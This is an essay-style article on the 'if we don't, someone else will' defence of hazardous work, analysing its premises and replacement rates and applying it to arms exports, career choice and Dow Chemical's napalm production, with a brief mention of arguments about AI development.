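# "If We Don't, Someone Else Will": Inevitability and Replaceability as Defences of Hazardous Conduct

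## The argument, its premises and its variants

People and organisations that do dangerous work often defend it by saying that refusal would change nothing, because a competitor would do the work instead or because the technology is coming anyway. Supporters of the British slave trade long ago made the same defence by pointing to their foreign rivals. The political theorist James Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls it the "inconsequence argument". Australian lawyers call its coal-mining form the market substitution argument, and critics of coal exports call it "the drug dealer's defence".

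The wording hardly changes from one field to the next. After Hong Kong's riot police used British-made tear gas on protesters in 2014, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said that they "could buy CS gas from the US". In a 1975 paper later published in Polish (Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*), the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines a scientist who is offered work on chemical weapons and reasons that someone else will do the research if he does not. Fulcher and O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Market Substitution, Climate Change and Coal Royalty Revenue in Queensland and NSW*, give the coal version as "if we don't mine it, someone else will". Many physicists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build the weapon first. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic develops powerful artificial intelligence (AI), wrote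 in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that if one company does not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast".

Each of these statements depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. Suppose a driver takes the last free parking space on a crowded street. If she had driven on, the driver behind her would have taken it within a minute. Her car fills the space, but her decision to park made almost no difference to how many spaces were left. Someone who says "if we don't, someone else will" is asking us to think of a weapons sale or a coal mine in the same way.

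### The four premises

Speakers usually voice one premise and leave three unspoken. In full, the argument runs:

1. Replacement premise: if we refrain, someone else will do it.
2. Equivalence premise: what the other party does will be at least as harmful, and as soon.
3. Difference premise: an act is wrong only so far as it makes the outcome worse than refraining would.
4. Options premise: the only choices are to do it or to stand aside without effect.

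Therefore, it is permissible for us to do it.

The replacement and equivalence premises together imply that the world would be no better if the agent refrained. The difference premise moves from that claim to a moral verdict, and the options premise rules out any other course of action that might have been better than both acting and refraining. If any of the four premises is false, the argument fails. The act might still be permissible for another reason, but the speaker would have to give it.

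The replacement premise is a prediction about other people, and it holds only if somebody else has the means, motive and opportunity to do the work. Street-level drug dealing is a good example. The Conversation's *Why the drug dealer's defence doesn't work for exporting coal* explains that the job takes little skill and pays better than the minimum wage, so when the police arrest a dealer, a new one soon takes their place. Where the work needs rare skill, a lot of capital or a government licence, there may be few replacements or none, and if nobody would step in, refusal prevents all of the harm.

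Equivalence requires much more than a willing rival. Glover points out that even if someone else will do it, the total consequences of taking part may still be worse than those of refusing. Christensen lists what an arms seller would have to know: how much of which products the buyer wants and when, what other suppliers are offering and at what price, whether they can meet the demand, and whether their governments might refuse or revoke the licences. Price matters because a cheaper seller leaves the buyer with money for more weapons. Timing matters too. If a rival would have done the same thing two years later, the harm done in those two years is attributable to the agent.

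Simple arithmetic connects the two premises. Suppose an agent would cause harm H by acting, and others would cause a share r of that harm if the agent refrained. The share r is the replacement rate, which energy economists call leakage. The act then adds (1 − r) × H to the harm in the world, so the defence succeeds only if r is at least 1. The philosopher William MacAskill (2014) applies the same subtraction to good works in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. In his example, Sophie saves ten lives a week in a charity job that a slightly less able applicant would otherwise have filled, saving nine. Here r is 0.9, but Sophie saves one more life a week than her replacement would, which is a great deal. An arms seller with the same replacement rate would still add a tenth of the harm the sale appeared to do, which would be enormous in a large enough trade.

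Nobody can observe what would have happened, so it also matters what the agent had reason to believe. Christensen separates a retrospective use of the argument ("the sale made no difference") from a prospective one ("the sale probably will make no difference"). He imagines an exporter who sells weapons despite strong evidence that no other supplier is offering the same ones in the same quantities or at the same price. It then turns out that others were offering them. The sale made no difference, but the exporter was willing to go ahead on evidence that it would. Anyone who relies on the argument must therefore have checked beforehand. Christensen adds that the initial presumption should be against the seller, because buyers do not usually pick a supplier who has no advantage over the others. That seems right well beyond the arms trade. For example, a firm that has told investors its product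 is better than anyone else's is poorly placed to answer critics by saying the product is interchangeable.

The difference premise belongs to consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge acts by their outcomes. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on Glover's paper, summarises his position: an act that really makes no difference isn't wrong, though acts that seem to make none often have side effects that do. Consequentialists compare an act with its alternatives, so they have trouble condemning it when the alternative is just as bad. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* claims instead that, on such theories, an act with bad consequences is wrong whether or not others are willing to do it. That is a misreading, or at least a minority reading. The essay's example is more convincing. A group of young men comes across an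 old man walking alone, and one of them is set on robbing him and cannot be talked out of it. If another member of the group robs the old man instead, hardly anyone would call the robber blameless.

Non-consequentialists can also give weight to counterfactuals. Christensen discusses Bernard Williams's case of a soldier who is about to murder twenty villagers but offers to spare nineteen if a traveller, Jim, kills one. Many non-consequentialists think Jim may do it, partly because that villager will die whatever he does. In Victor Tadros's variation, the soldier means to kill a single villager and offers Jim some jellybeans to do it himself. Tadros thinks it would surely be wrong for Jim to accept. The villager is no worse off in either version. So on this view, the fact that he would have died anyway can help to make killing him permissible when it saves nineteen lives, but is far from enough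 when the gain is some jellybeans. An exporter who profits from selling weapons looks closer to the jellybean case, although Christensen notes that Jim gets his reward only if the villager dies, whereas the exporter makes the same money even if the weapons are never used.

MacAskill, who puts more weight on replaceability than most philosophers, also does not accept the difference premise without limit. He argues that a petrochemical engineer makes nobody worse off by taking a job that would otherwise go to someone equally productive, and that taking it can be the better choice if she gives away much of her salary. He does not extend this to hit men or concentration camp guards. His reasons are partly consequentialist, but he also holds that there are strong moral reasons against such careers that do not depend on outcomes. Someone who accepts the difference premise without limit cannot appeal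 to those reasons, and can rule out such careers only if their side effects are always bad enough.

The options premise, that the agent can only carry on or withdraw alone, is the easiest to overlook because it is built into the question "would you rather we did it, or they did?" Agents usually have other options. A scientist who turns down weapons work may take up something useful, and a refusal on principle may shift opinion among colleagues. A firm can lobby for a law that also binds its rivals, or make a conditional commitment, which is a promise to refrain if named others also refrain. If one company's withdrawal would achieve nothing but an agreement among five companies would achieve a lot, replacement and equivalence would both be true, but the argument would still fail because the company could seek that agreement.

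### Replaceability, inevitability and competition

People use the slogan to make three different claims. A speaker who pleads replaceability has a particular rival or a known group of rivals in mind, as Hammond did when he pointed to the United States. One can check this claim by looking at the rival's capacity, prices and intentions.

The inevitability claim is that the technology or the harm will arrive whatever any particular agent chooses, so it needs no named rival. Amodei makes this claim as well, a sentence before the remark about other companies, when he writes that the creation of powerful AI "was probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". The claim is harder to test, and it also proves less than it seems to. The fact that everyone eventually dies does not excuse murder. Similarly, even if a technology is certain to arrive eventually, its date, its safeguards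 and its first owners may all remain open, and the equivalence premise is about these.

The competition claim is that the agent would go under if it refrained. This can be true even when the replacement premise is false. A company might depend on one dangerous product that nobody else knows how to make, so that giving it up would bankrupt the company and remove the danger to the public entirely. In a milder version, competition makes a firm less careful without threatening its survival. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a critical review of Amodei's essay, quotes a passage of this kind, in which Amodei expects the commercial race to make it "increasingly hard" for companies to focus on the danger of AI systems acting on their own against human interests. Amodei concludes there that legislation is needed, so he treats competitive pressure as a reason for rules that bind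 everyone.

These claims differ in whether they justify conduct or only excuse it. A justification shows that an act was not wrong, whereas an excuse concedes that it was wrong and reduces the blame. Breaking a neighbour's window to reach a choking child is justified, while breaking it when sleepwalking is only excused. If all four premises hold, replaceability and inevitability offer a justification, since nobody is worse off and there was nothing better to do. Competition offers only an excuse. The people whom a product injures gain nothing from the survival of the company that made it, so the threat of bankruptcy can explain why the managers gave in without showing that they were right to. Butterflies and Wheels draws the same distinction for people who took part in atrocities to avoid punishment or death, since the threat softens our judgement of them but does not make what they did right.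 Losing market share is a much weaker excuse than facing such a threat.

An agent whose replaceability does not justify an act may still hope that it excuses the act, and the psychology of blame offers some support for this. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) model how people assign responsibility. In their model, an observer imagines replacing the person and judges how likely it is that the outcome would have been different. The model predicts that people hold someone more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace. This would help explain why the defence appeals even to listeners who could not name the moral principle behind it. However, the model describes how people actually assign blame, and the robbery example suggests that in some cases they should blame a replaceable offender more than they do.

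### Two neighbouring arguments

"Better us than them" is the claim that things will go better if we do the work, because whoever replaced us would do it with fewer scruples. This is stronger than the basic defence, which is only that things will go no worse. In *The Morality of Substitution Intervention*, Christensen finds the stronger claim in British politicians' case for arming Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen. They argued that sales gave Britain influence, which it would use more benignly than another supplier would. An appeal to national interest, by contrast, is based on a benefit to the country, and it would apply even if nobody else were willing to do the work. In 1967, for example, the president of Dow Chemical defended the manufacture of napalm by citing a duty to supply American soldiers, and did not claim that another firm would step in (Doan, *Dow Will Direct Its Efforts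 Toward a Better Tomorrow*).

Speakers move between these variants, often in quick succession. In *Turnbull praised and criticised for his stance on coal*, Caruana reports the Australian prime minister Malcolm Turnbull saying that ending the country's coal exports would not reduce global emissions "one iota", and then that it would arguably increase them, because Australian coal is cleaner than most. The first remark is the plain defence and the second is "better us than them". The bomb project mixed the two from the start, because physicists who feared a German bomb cared who built one first.

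The slide matters because the two claims need different evidence and support different conclusions. If our doing the work is no worse than someone else's doing it, we have at most permission to do it, and our motive must be something else, such as profit, jobs or curiosity. If our doing it is better, we have a positive reason to do it and perhaps even a duty. This second claim is far more flattering to the speaker but harder to establish, because the speaker must show that the likely replacement is worse and that the promised restraint happens. Christensen accepts that an argument of this form could succeed in other conflicts, but rejects it for Yemen because Britain had not plausibly used its influence to achieve enough good to offset the harm.

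The replacement and equivalence premises are factual and can be tested against evidence from markets, archives and rival laboratories. The difference premise is moral, so such evidence cannot settle it. The options premise combines a factual question, what else the agent could have done, with a moral one, how much trouble and expense the agent was obliged to accept in trying to do it. It makes sense to examine the facts first, because if refusal would have prevented a serious harm, the defence fails by its own standard, and nobody needs to decide whether it is wrong to do what someone else would have done anyway.

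## Replaceability and the arms trade

Replacement is full when somebody else does the same harm on the same scale and at the same time, so that the replacement rate r is 1. It can fall short of this in three ways. Replacement is partial when others make up only some of the shortfall, as when a buyer who wanted a hundred missiles from one country can find only sixty elsewhere. It is delayed when others make up the whole shortfall, but later. It is degraded when the substitute does less damage, perhaps because it is less accurate or breaks down more often. These often occur together. For example, a government that loses its main supplier may wait two years for fewer and worse weapons.

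Suppose that a product will kill 100 people a year for the next ten years, after which nobody will be able to sell it. If its maker refuses to produce it, there is a 90% chance that a rival will start selling it six months later and a 10% chance that nobody will. If nobody does, the refusal saves all 1,000 lives. If the rival does, it saves the 50 people who would have died in the first six months. The expected saving is therefore

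0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 50 = 145 lives.

A maker who says "someone else will do it" is probably right in this case, but with a replacement rate of 0.855, going ahead still causes 145 more deaths in expectation than refraining. Most of that difference comes from the 10% chance that no rival appears, which people ignore when they treat a 90% chance of replacement as a certainty. If the rival's version were also a little less deadly and killed 80 people a year, refraining would save 316 lives in expectation.

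The saving depends partly on the fixed end date. If the rival would sell the product for a full ten years from its later start, the six-month delay would postpone deaths without reducing their number, and the saving would be only the 100 lives from the no-rival case. It would disappear altogether only if replacement were certain as well as complete.

### The chain of replacements

This calculation treats the rival as otherwise idle, when it would usually have been doing something else. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, applies this point to choosing a job. His "Simple Analysis" compares a worker with the person who would otherwise have had the post. But that person would have left another post for somebody else to fill, and so on. Todd calls this chain the Iteration Effect, and his "Sophisticated Analysis" accounts for all of it.

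Suppose an engineer turns down a job designing missiles. The runner-up accepts it and leaves a firm that makes wind turbines, which then hires a graduate who would otherwise have taught physics. If the runner-up is less able, the refusal slightly weakens the missile programme. The turbine firm also loses the runner-up, a school loses a teacher, and the engineer will do some good or harm in whatever job she takes instead. The overall effect could be good or bad, and anyone who says "they would only have hired the next person" has considered only the first replacement.

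The people in the chain also have their own aims. *Replaceability with differing priorities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that someone who takes a job from an equally suitable candidate may mostly be advancing that candidate's priorities, because the candidate is now free to pursue them elsewhere. This weakens a familiar argument for taking weapons work to keep a less scrupulous person out of the post, since that person will probably apply to another arms company.

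Much the same is true of firms. A shipyard that agrees to build a frigate another country refused to build may have to delay a different customer's ship, and the calculation should also include what that customer would have done with its ship.

### Replaceable workers

MacAskill uses replaceability mainly to argue for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. Sophie's charity could easily replace her as a worker, but probably nobody would replace her as a donor. He also argues that it is often better to earn the money in a "morally controversial" career, such as working for an arms company, than in a more innocent one that pays less.

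MacAskill's argument is strongest in cases like the petrochemical engineer's, because carbon emissions harm the same people whoever causes them. A wheat speculator is a harder case. She will make different trades from the person she replaced and so hurt different people, who are worse off because of her even if the total harm is no greater. MacAskill thinks her career can still be the right choice if the damage is an unintended side effect and she either does less of it than her replacement would have or raises so much for charity that the good far outweighs it. Weapons seem closer to the wheat case, because a bomb from another designer or country would probably fall on different people.

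MacAskill's wartime example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately less efficiently than a replacement would have, and spent the proceeds on saving 1,200 Jews. Schindler was replaceable and still right to stay, but his example doesn't defend someone who does the job as well as possible and keeps the money. MacAskill also grants that personal integrity can count against such work, as in Bernard Williams's case of George, who is offered a job making chemical weapons.

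80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that MacAskill and Todd founded, later retreated from the idea. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd wrote that an employer who loses its first choice may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary, and that the first choice is often much better than the second. Even if replacement halves a person's impact, he added, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". He apologised for the "misleadingly simple" version that the organisation had sometimes presented in its early days, including as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs.

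Even so, the replacement premise is more plausible for an individual worker than for an employer. Boeing can replace one engineer within months, but an air force that flies Boeing's aircraft would need much longer to replace Boeing. The engineer's excuse therefore does not automatically apply to a minister who licenses exports.

### Why weapons are poor substitutes for one another

Ministers use the argument anyway. Defenders of arms sales to apartheid South Africa made it, and Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* repeats an allegation that Prince Charles used it to explain his appearance at an arms fair in Dubai. President Donald Trump gave the best-known recent example on 20 November 2018, seven weeks after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. Trump said that Saudi Arabia had agreed to buy $110 billion of military equipment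 from Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and other American contractors. "If we foolishly cancel these contracts", he said, Russia and China would be "the enormous beneficiaries".

He was concerned that America would lose business. A moral defence would require the claim that people in Yemen, where Saudi Arabia was fighting a war, would be no safer if the contracts lapsed, but he did not make that claim. He also assumed that Russia and China could supply what the Saudis wanted.

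*If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023), a study by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, finds that assumption broadly accepted in the executive branch, Congress and the defence industry. Some weapons fit it. Factories all over the world make small arms of roughly comparable quality, and tear gas is probably similar, so Philip Hammond may well have been right about Hong Kong. But few manufacturers make advanced fighter aircraft, and those aircraft are much less alike.

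A buyer that switches to another supplier's fighters must also retrain its pilots and mechanics and set up a new supply of spare parts. The new aircraft has to work with the radars, missiles and communications the buyer already owns, and making it do so can be prohibitively expensive or impossible. The old aircraft still need parts from the supplier the buyer has abandoned. Some governments pay for American weapons with American aid, and a rival seller may not offer the same help. Writing in Defense One (2023), the Stimson researchers concluded that partners can switch suppliers but that doing so is "no small feat".

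Russia's customers faced the same difficulty when its weapons' poor performance in Ukraine gave them a reason of their own to switch suppliers. The Soufan Center (2023) judged that India, Algeria and Vietnam could not switch immediately and would probably keep ordering from Moscow for years.

The Stimson researchers also notice a tension between the replaceability defence and the claim that arms sales bring influence. A supplier has leverage only if the buyer would find it hard to go elsewhere. The British politicians who promised to restrain Saudi Arabia by arming it assumed that it depended on Britain, whereas Hammond's defence of the tear gas sales assumed that Hong Kong had plenty of other sellers. A government cannot easily make both claims about the same product, though it could make them about different ones.

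### Germany and the Eurofighter

A supplier of one component can sometimes stop the sale of the whole weapon. Germany stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia in 2018, after Khashoggi's murder. Saudi Arabia already flew 72 Eurofighter Typhoons, and Britain wanted to sell it 48 more. According to the broadcaster DW, Britain needed German approval because Germany helps build the aircraft. Germany withheld that approval until January 2024. Tran (2024), in *Germany, Eurofighter and Saudi Arabia*, puts the reported value of the blocked order at £10 billion.

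Germany's refusal stopped Britain, a willing seller, for more than five years, even though the usual replaceability argument would treat Britain as the "someone else" who would sell if Germany would not. The remaining possible replacement was a different aircraft, the French Rafale. Saudi Arabia had shown interest in it but had not bought it by the time Germany gave way.

It is harder to say how many people Germany's refusal protected. Saudi Arabia kept its 72 Eurofighters, and since fighters take years to build, some of the 48 might not have arrived before 2024 anyway. Germany was also in an unusual position because it could veto the sale as a partner in making the aircraft. A country that makes complete weapons on its own can withhold only those weapons. And if a partner uses its veto often, the others may leave it out of the next project.

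The refusal did not last, either. Al-Monitor (2024) describes growing pressure on Berlin to allow the sale, and Tran links the change of policy both to the war in Gaza and to Saudi interest in the Rafale. If he is right, the prospect of replacement helped end the refusal before any replacement took place. A buyer therefore has good reason to show interest in a rival supplier's aircraft even if it does not intend to buy them, and an exporter should not treat that interest as proof that it will.

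In public, German ministers gave a different reason, the defence of Israel. The foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, announced the change during a visit to Israel, and Jennings (2024) reports that it followed a German minister's remark that Saudi Eurofighters had been intercepting Houthi missiles bound for Israel. Robert Habeck, the economy minister, gave the same reason but conceded that human rights in Saudi Arabia still did not meet German standards, according to The Aviationist's *Germany Drops Objection To Supplying Eurofighter Jets To Saudi Arabia* (2024). Christensen (2019), in *Arming the Outlaws*, examines this kind of argument, which holds that even oppressive or aggressive states can have legitimate security interests that justify arming them. The argument does not depend on replaceability, because if the jets do more good than harm, Germany should approve them even when nobody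 else would supply any.

The United States has a similar veto over much of the world's arms trade. Caverley (2017), in *Slowing the Proliferation of Major Conventional Weapons*, cites a report that Washington blocked South Korea from exporting its T-50 jet to Uzbekistan. He argues that America's huge share of the market lets it slow the spread of dangerous technology and reduce what poorer countries spend on weapons. A dominant supplier therefore has a weak case for claiming that its choices make no difference.

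### Buyers who switched

Buyers do sometimes turn to another supplier, and Pakistan is the clearest case in the Stimson study. The United States repeatedly suspended military aid to Pakistan, notably over its nuclear weapons programme and after military coups, and Pakistan's arms imports from China rose sharply during the suspensions. China has been Pakistan's largest supplier since the 1960s, accounting for more than 40% of its arms imports.

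For most of that time the replacements were inferior. During the Cold War, China mainly sent small arms and less advanced equipment. The Soviet Union could have matched American technology, but Pakistan bought almost nothing from it because changing sides was too difficult. China's weapons have since improved, and China and Pakistan now jointly produce a fighter, the JF-17. Yet Pakistan has continued to make concessions to Washington to keep its American F-16s flying. The replacement rate was therefore well below 1 for decades but has been rising, so the defence, which was false in 1980, may be closer to the truth now.

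Turkey bought Russia's S-400 air defence system over American objections, and the United States expelled it from the F-35 fighter programme. Turkey's switch to a rival supplier did not go much further. When it could not buy from the United States, it turned overwhelmingly to other members of NATO, the Western military alliance. As of early 2023 it had held off activating the S-400 and was pressing the United States to sell it more F-16s. The allies also limited Turkey's choices by acting together. Several European Union countries suspended arms sales to it at the same time, after Turkish operations against Kurdish groups in northern Syria.

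Refusing to sell a country weapons can work for a few years but help create a competitor that makes later refusals less effective. The United States embargoed arms sales to Turkey from 1975 to 1978, after Turkey occupied part of Cyprus. The embargo caused a severe shortage and spurred Turkey to build its own arms industry. Turkey has since cut the share of its equipment that it buys abroad from 70% to 30%, and it now exports weapons. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, says newer suppliers have supplemented or even displaced established ones with products that include Turkish drones. The embargo was not the only cause of the Turkish industry's growth.

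Armed drones may be another example. Caverley quotes an Israeli specialist, Tal Inbar, who blames America's export limits for the rise of Chinese strike drones. Caverley finds the remark "a bit cute", since Israel became the world's dominant drone exporter largely because of the same American restraint. In both cases, another country moved into a market the United States had left open.

Attempts to replace a missing supplier can fail. *Arms export controls and the proliferation of military technology* describes Australia's effort to develop its own electronic self-protection equipment for fast jets, a technology that export controls had prevented it from obtaining. Australia abandoned the work in 2009, for reasons that are still debated. The study advises governments in this position to expect high costs and uncertain results.

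### What embargoes change

*Arms imports in the wake of embargoes* (Bove and Böhmelt, 2021) uses records of major weapons transfers from 1960 to 2018 to compare countries whose warring neighbour was under an arms embargo with countries whose warring neighbour was not. Embargoes reduced direct arms imports into the target state, but imports into neighbouring countries rose by more than 70%.

An obvious explanation is that the neighbours were passing weapons across the border. Bove and Böhmelt regard the pattern as consistent with this but do not claim to have proved it. The neighbours might instead have been arming themselves out of fear. An embargo next door did not make a country more likely to become involved in a war with another state, which counts somewhat against fear as the explanation, although a country can fear a war that never comes. There is also some reason to doubt smuggling,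 because the main results concern weapons such as aircraft, artillery and ships, which are much harder to smuggle than rifles. However, a separate analysis of small-arms deals supported the same conclusion.

The 70% figure measures the growth in the neighbours' own imports, not a replacement rate. Nobody knows what share of those weapons, if any, reached the state under embargo, so the replacement rate could be anything from nearly zero to quite high.

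Bove and Böhmelt's findings on individual exporters matter more for the defence. Exporters that cut their sales to a state under embargo tended to increase their sales to its neighbours. If those weapons then crossed the border, much of the replacement came from the suppliers that had officially stopped selling. Such a supplier cannot excuse itself by saying that someone else would have sold the weapons, because it could have prevented part of the leakage by tracking its own exports.

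### When another seller really is ready

Suppose an exporter has checked all this and full replacement is certain. Christensen argues that selling can still make things worse, because the exporter shows the regime's victims that it does not care what happens to them. He calls the distress this causes an "expressed harm". Offers and invitations cause it too. Britain has invited Bahrain, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia to the arms fair that London hosts every two years. If Britain sells a regime tear gas, the United States will not fill the same order, but both countries can invite the regime's generals to an arms fair, and each invitation adds to the insult.

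This harm is real, and the point is clever because it uses the same consequentialist reasoning as the defence. But the harm seems small compared with what the weapons do. A government that expected a sale to bring thousands of jobs could admit the insult and say that the jobs outweighed it, and Christensen accepts that expressed harm is not decisive by itself. He suggests that the exporter might remedy it by sharing its profits with the victims. Britain, for example, could have given much of the tear gas money to Hong Kong's democracy movement. He does not expect any government to do this.

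Christensen raises another objection that does not depend on anyone's feelings. A funeral director profits from death by easing the grief it causes, whereas an arms exporter who appeals to replaceability profits from the victims' weakness, and from the presence of other willing sellers, while helping the victims' oppressor. He regards this as exploitation but does not develop the argument.

The most useful part in practice is his distinction between conditional and unconditional exporters. A conditional exporter sells to an oppressive regime only when it expects the sale to make no difference, whereas an unconditional exporter would sell anyway. Only the first is guided by the argument, and one would expect it to refuse orders that no rival could fill and to keep careful track of the rest. British policy on Hong Kong did not fit this description. In July 2015, ten months after police had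 used tear gas on protesters, the government gave a firm an open licence to sell Hong Kong unlimited quantities of tear gas, CS grenades and crowd-control ammunition. Nobody records the value of sales under such licences, so the government could not know that a rival would have sold as much.

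## Dow Chemical's napalm and other chemical products

Chemical suppliers ought to be easier to replace than makers of fighter jets. Napalm, the jellied petrol that American aircraft dropped on Vietnam, was a simple mixture. The biologist George Wald, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1970, listed its ingredients as polystyrene (a common plastic), benzene and petrol. In May 1968 Catholic protesters made a crude version themselves and used it to burn draft records in Catonsville, Maryland. If the replacement premise is true of any weapon, it should be true of napalm.

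### How Dow became the only supplier

The original napalm dates from 1942, but in 1965 the US Air Force switched to a formula thickened with polystyrene. According to *Dow Chemical’s Best Known Product Was A Tragic Part Of American History*, by the Michigan radio station WFMK, the Pentagon invited bids from the 17 American companies that made the plastic, and Dow Chemical was one of the winners. Dow made its napalm at a small plant in Torrance, California. Contakes and Jashinsky (2016) recount in *Ethical Responsibilities in Military-Related Work* that the work employed about ten people and that none of the three executives who ran Dow knew about it until the protests began.

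Those protests followed magazine reports and photographs of napalm's victims, and they targeted several suppliers, including United Aircraft and Witco Chemical. EBSCO's *Dow Chemical Company* (2013) says that the other manufacturers eventually stopped making napalm because of protests and bad publicity. Dow continued making it, and by late 1967 it was the only producer.

The campus campaign began with a march at Berkeley in October 1966, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm*. A year later, police with clubs broke up a sit-in against Dow's recruiters at the University of Wisconsin, and the fighting injured 75 protesters and 10 officers. The following week, Harvard students barricaded a Dow laboratory director in a conference room for seven hours, as Time's *Ire Against Fire* reported.

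Dow's directors spent two days of a 1967 board meeting on the ethics of the napalm contract. Doan, the company's president, later recalled that by the end of the first day, three or four of them looked ready to oppose it. Each came to Doan's office the next morning and agreed to continue. In his public statement that year, he wrote that the board had found "no other choice".

He based this on the duty to supply soldiers. He also pointed out that Dow had not invented napalm and that the contract had brought in about $5 million the year before, less than half of one per cent of sales. He said that there had been other producers, but nothing more about them.

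Dow could not easily have defended making napalm by arguing both that American soldiers needed it and that another company would have supplied it. If another company would have supplied the same napalm, the soldiers would have been just as well protected without Dow. Their need gave Dow in particular a reason to make napalm only if Dow was hard to replace, and in that case refusing would also have spared some of the people the napalm burned.

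Doan might have replied that a duty to contribute does not depend on making a difference. A conscript cannot excuse himself by pointing out that the army will find somebody else. That view is reasonable but difficult to reconcile with the difference premise. Someone who thinks he must do his share of a good thing even when others would do it for him will struggle to explain why he may take part in a bad thing because others would do it anyway.

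### Who said that somebody else would make it

Dow's defenders outside the company were more willing to make the argument. Two days after the Harvard sit-in, 14 editors of The Harvard Crimson dissented from the student newspaper's support for the protest. In *The Wrong Way to Peace* (1967), they wrote that if Dow stopped making napalm, "dozens of companies" would compete for the contract. They concluded that the sit-in was "irrelevant", a criticism of the protesters' tactics, but they did not say that Dow was therefore entitled to make napalm.

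Second Lieutenant William Hickman read about the sit-in while on radio watch in a village south-west of Saigon. He wrote to The Harvard Crimson that Dow was the result of policy, not its source, and that "if it was not Dow it would be somebody else". He also argued that one weapon could replace another, since it made very little difference whether napalm, a bomb or a shell killed the enemy. But he then explained that napalm could kill men in bunkers that artillery and bombs often could not reach, so he did not really think the weapons were interchangeable.

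Doan came closest to the argument when he quoted a letter from an army enlisted man, who wrote that the war "would not end" if companies like Dow refused to make napalm and other supplies. This is true, but ending the war is too demanding a test, because a refusal could leave the war going and still mean that fewer people burned to death.

Other Dow spokesmen appealed to duty, as Doan did. The chairman, Carl Gerstacker, called the company "a supplier of goods" and not a policy maker, and said that "simple good citizenship" required it to supply the military. The Ann Arbor News article *Dow Chemical Recruiter Triggers U-M Teach-In* (1967) covered a debate at the University of Michigan's law school, where Richard Barker, a Dow lawyer, said that the American government was "basically a moral and ethical" one and that a corporation had no business commenting on tactics. The law school's dean,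 Francis Allen, accused Dow's critics of looking for a scapegoat. This objection to singling out one company would apply even if no other company could make napalm.

Joseph Sax, a law professor, replied to Allen that the protesters wanted a symbol, much as opponents of segregation had when they boycotted the bus company in Montgomery, Alabama. His reply also answers the Crimson editors. The Montgomery boycotters hoped to change the policy everywhere, not just on one company's buses, and such a campaign can succeed even if its immediate target is easy to replace.

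### What happened when Dow stopped

Dow's contract expired in May 1969, though few people noticed until Time's *Dow Drops Napalm* reported it that autumn. The Global Nonviolent Action Database dates Dow's loss of the new contract to June. American Electric, a company in the Los Angeles area, won it. As Wald understood it, the company had previously made only the containers.

*Who Are the Mad Bombers?* (Newsreel, 1970) lists military contracts that show how quickly American Electric took over from Dow. On 11 July 1969 American Electric received a contract to supply 4.5 million pounds of napalm and load it into bomb cases. In October it won another, worth $9.2 million, for filled firebombs. Wald put the value of Dow's napalm business at about $10 million by 1969, so American Electric seems to have replaced it on a similar scale, although the October figure includes the bombs as well as the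 napalm.

The first of these came six to ten weeks after Dow's contract ended. Production may have paused in that time, but the contract dates don't show whether deliveries did too, and the air force could have drawn on its stocks. The replacement rate in 1969 was therefore probably close to 1, as the Crimson editors had predicted.

It is less clear that the editors were right about 1967. Dow's contract ended on schedule, which gave the air force time to find another supplier. If Dow had quit two years earlier, no other company would have been making napalm, and several had already decided that it was not worth the bad publicity. The editors needed to count the companies willing to make napalm, but they seem to have counted all those able to.

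Still, napalm's ingredients were ordinary and Dow's plant was tiny, so a new supplier would probably have needed months rather than years. The government could also have used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets it require companies to accept military orders. If Dow had refused in 1967, it would most likely have delayed production. Even a short delay might have saved civilians, because aircraft that lack napalm one month do not necessarily drop twice as much the next. But they might have dropped other bombs instead, and if Doan was right about napalm's value in battle, more American soldiers would have died.

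The companies that had already left could each have said truthfully that "somebody else", namely Dow, would make up the difference. Their departure achieved little because Dow stayed. The last supplier, however, has no current rival to point to, so it must predict that another company will start or resume making the product.

Nobody has established whether Dow wanted to keep the contract. *Napalm Burned at City Hall*, a history in the Long Beach newspaper Beachcomber, says the company gave it up because of the publicity. Contakes and Jashinsky mention rumours that Dow deliberately bid too high, but note that its official history contains no evidence of this. Wald asked sarcastically what had become of Dow's "simple good citizenship". A fair answer is that the soldiers no longer needed Dow once another company was ready to supply them. If the directors reasoned this way, they used replaceability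 as a reason to stop making a weapon, though it is usually used to justify continuing.

The change of supplier also deprived the protesters of their best-known target. Students at Notre Dame locked up a Dow recruiter months after the company had stopped making napalm. Activists found the new manufacturer, American Electric, and planned a protest at Long Beach City Hall in December 1969, but the company never became as well known as Dow.

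### A contract Dow could afford to lose

Dow could not argue that it needed napalm to survive. Barker guessed that napalm brought in less than $650,000 a year in profit. Doan said in an interview for Petrank's *Dow Spokesman Contends Napalm Still Useful Tool* (1968) that financial considerations would not decide the matter. Petrank also found no sign of government pressure on the company.

Any commercial pressure on Dow was to stop making napalm. An estimated 5,000 shareholders had sold their stock over it, and Doan worried that a brilliant scientist might refuse even to be interviewed. Critics questioned the company's figures. Wald, for example, could not see why napalm should cost the government $5 million when its ingredients were so cheap and fewer than a dozen workers made it. But even if the profits were several times what Barker suggested, losing them would hardly have affected Dow.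 This makes it more likely that Doan was sincere about his duty to the soldiers, and harder to argue that competition left him no choice.

By November 1968 he had lost faith in the war. He told Petrank that it had "gotten completely out of hand" and that he favoured immediate withdrawal, but he still thought the soldiers needed napalm while they were there. "No other choice" was thus a moral conclusion rather than a description of Dow's options, which went well beyond continuing or quitting.

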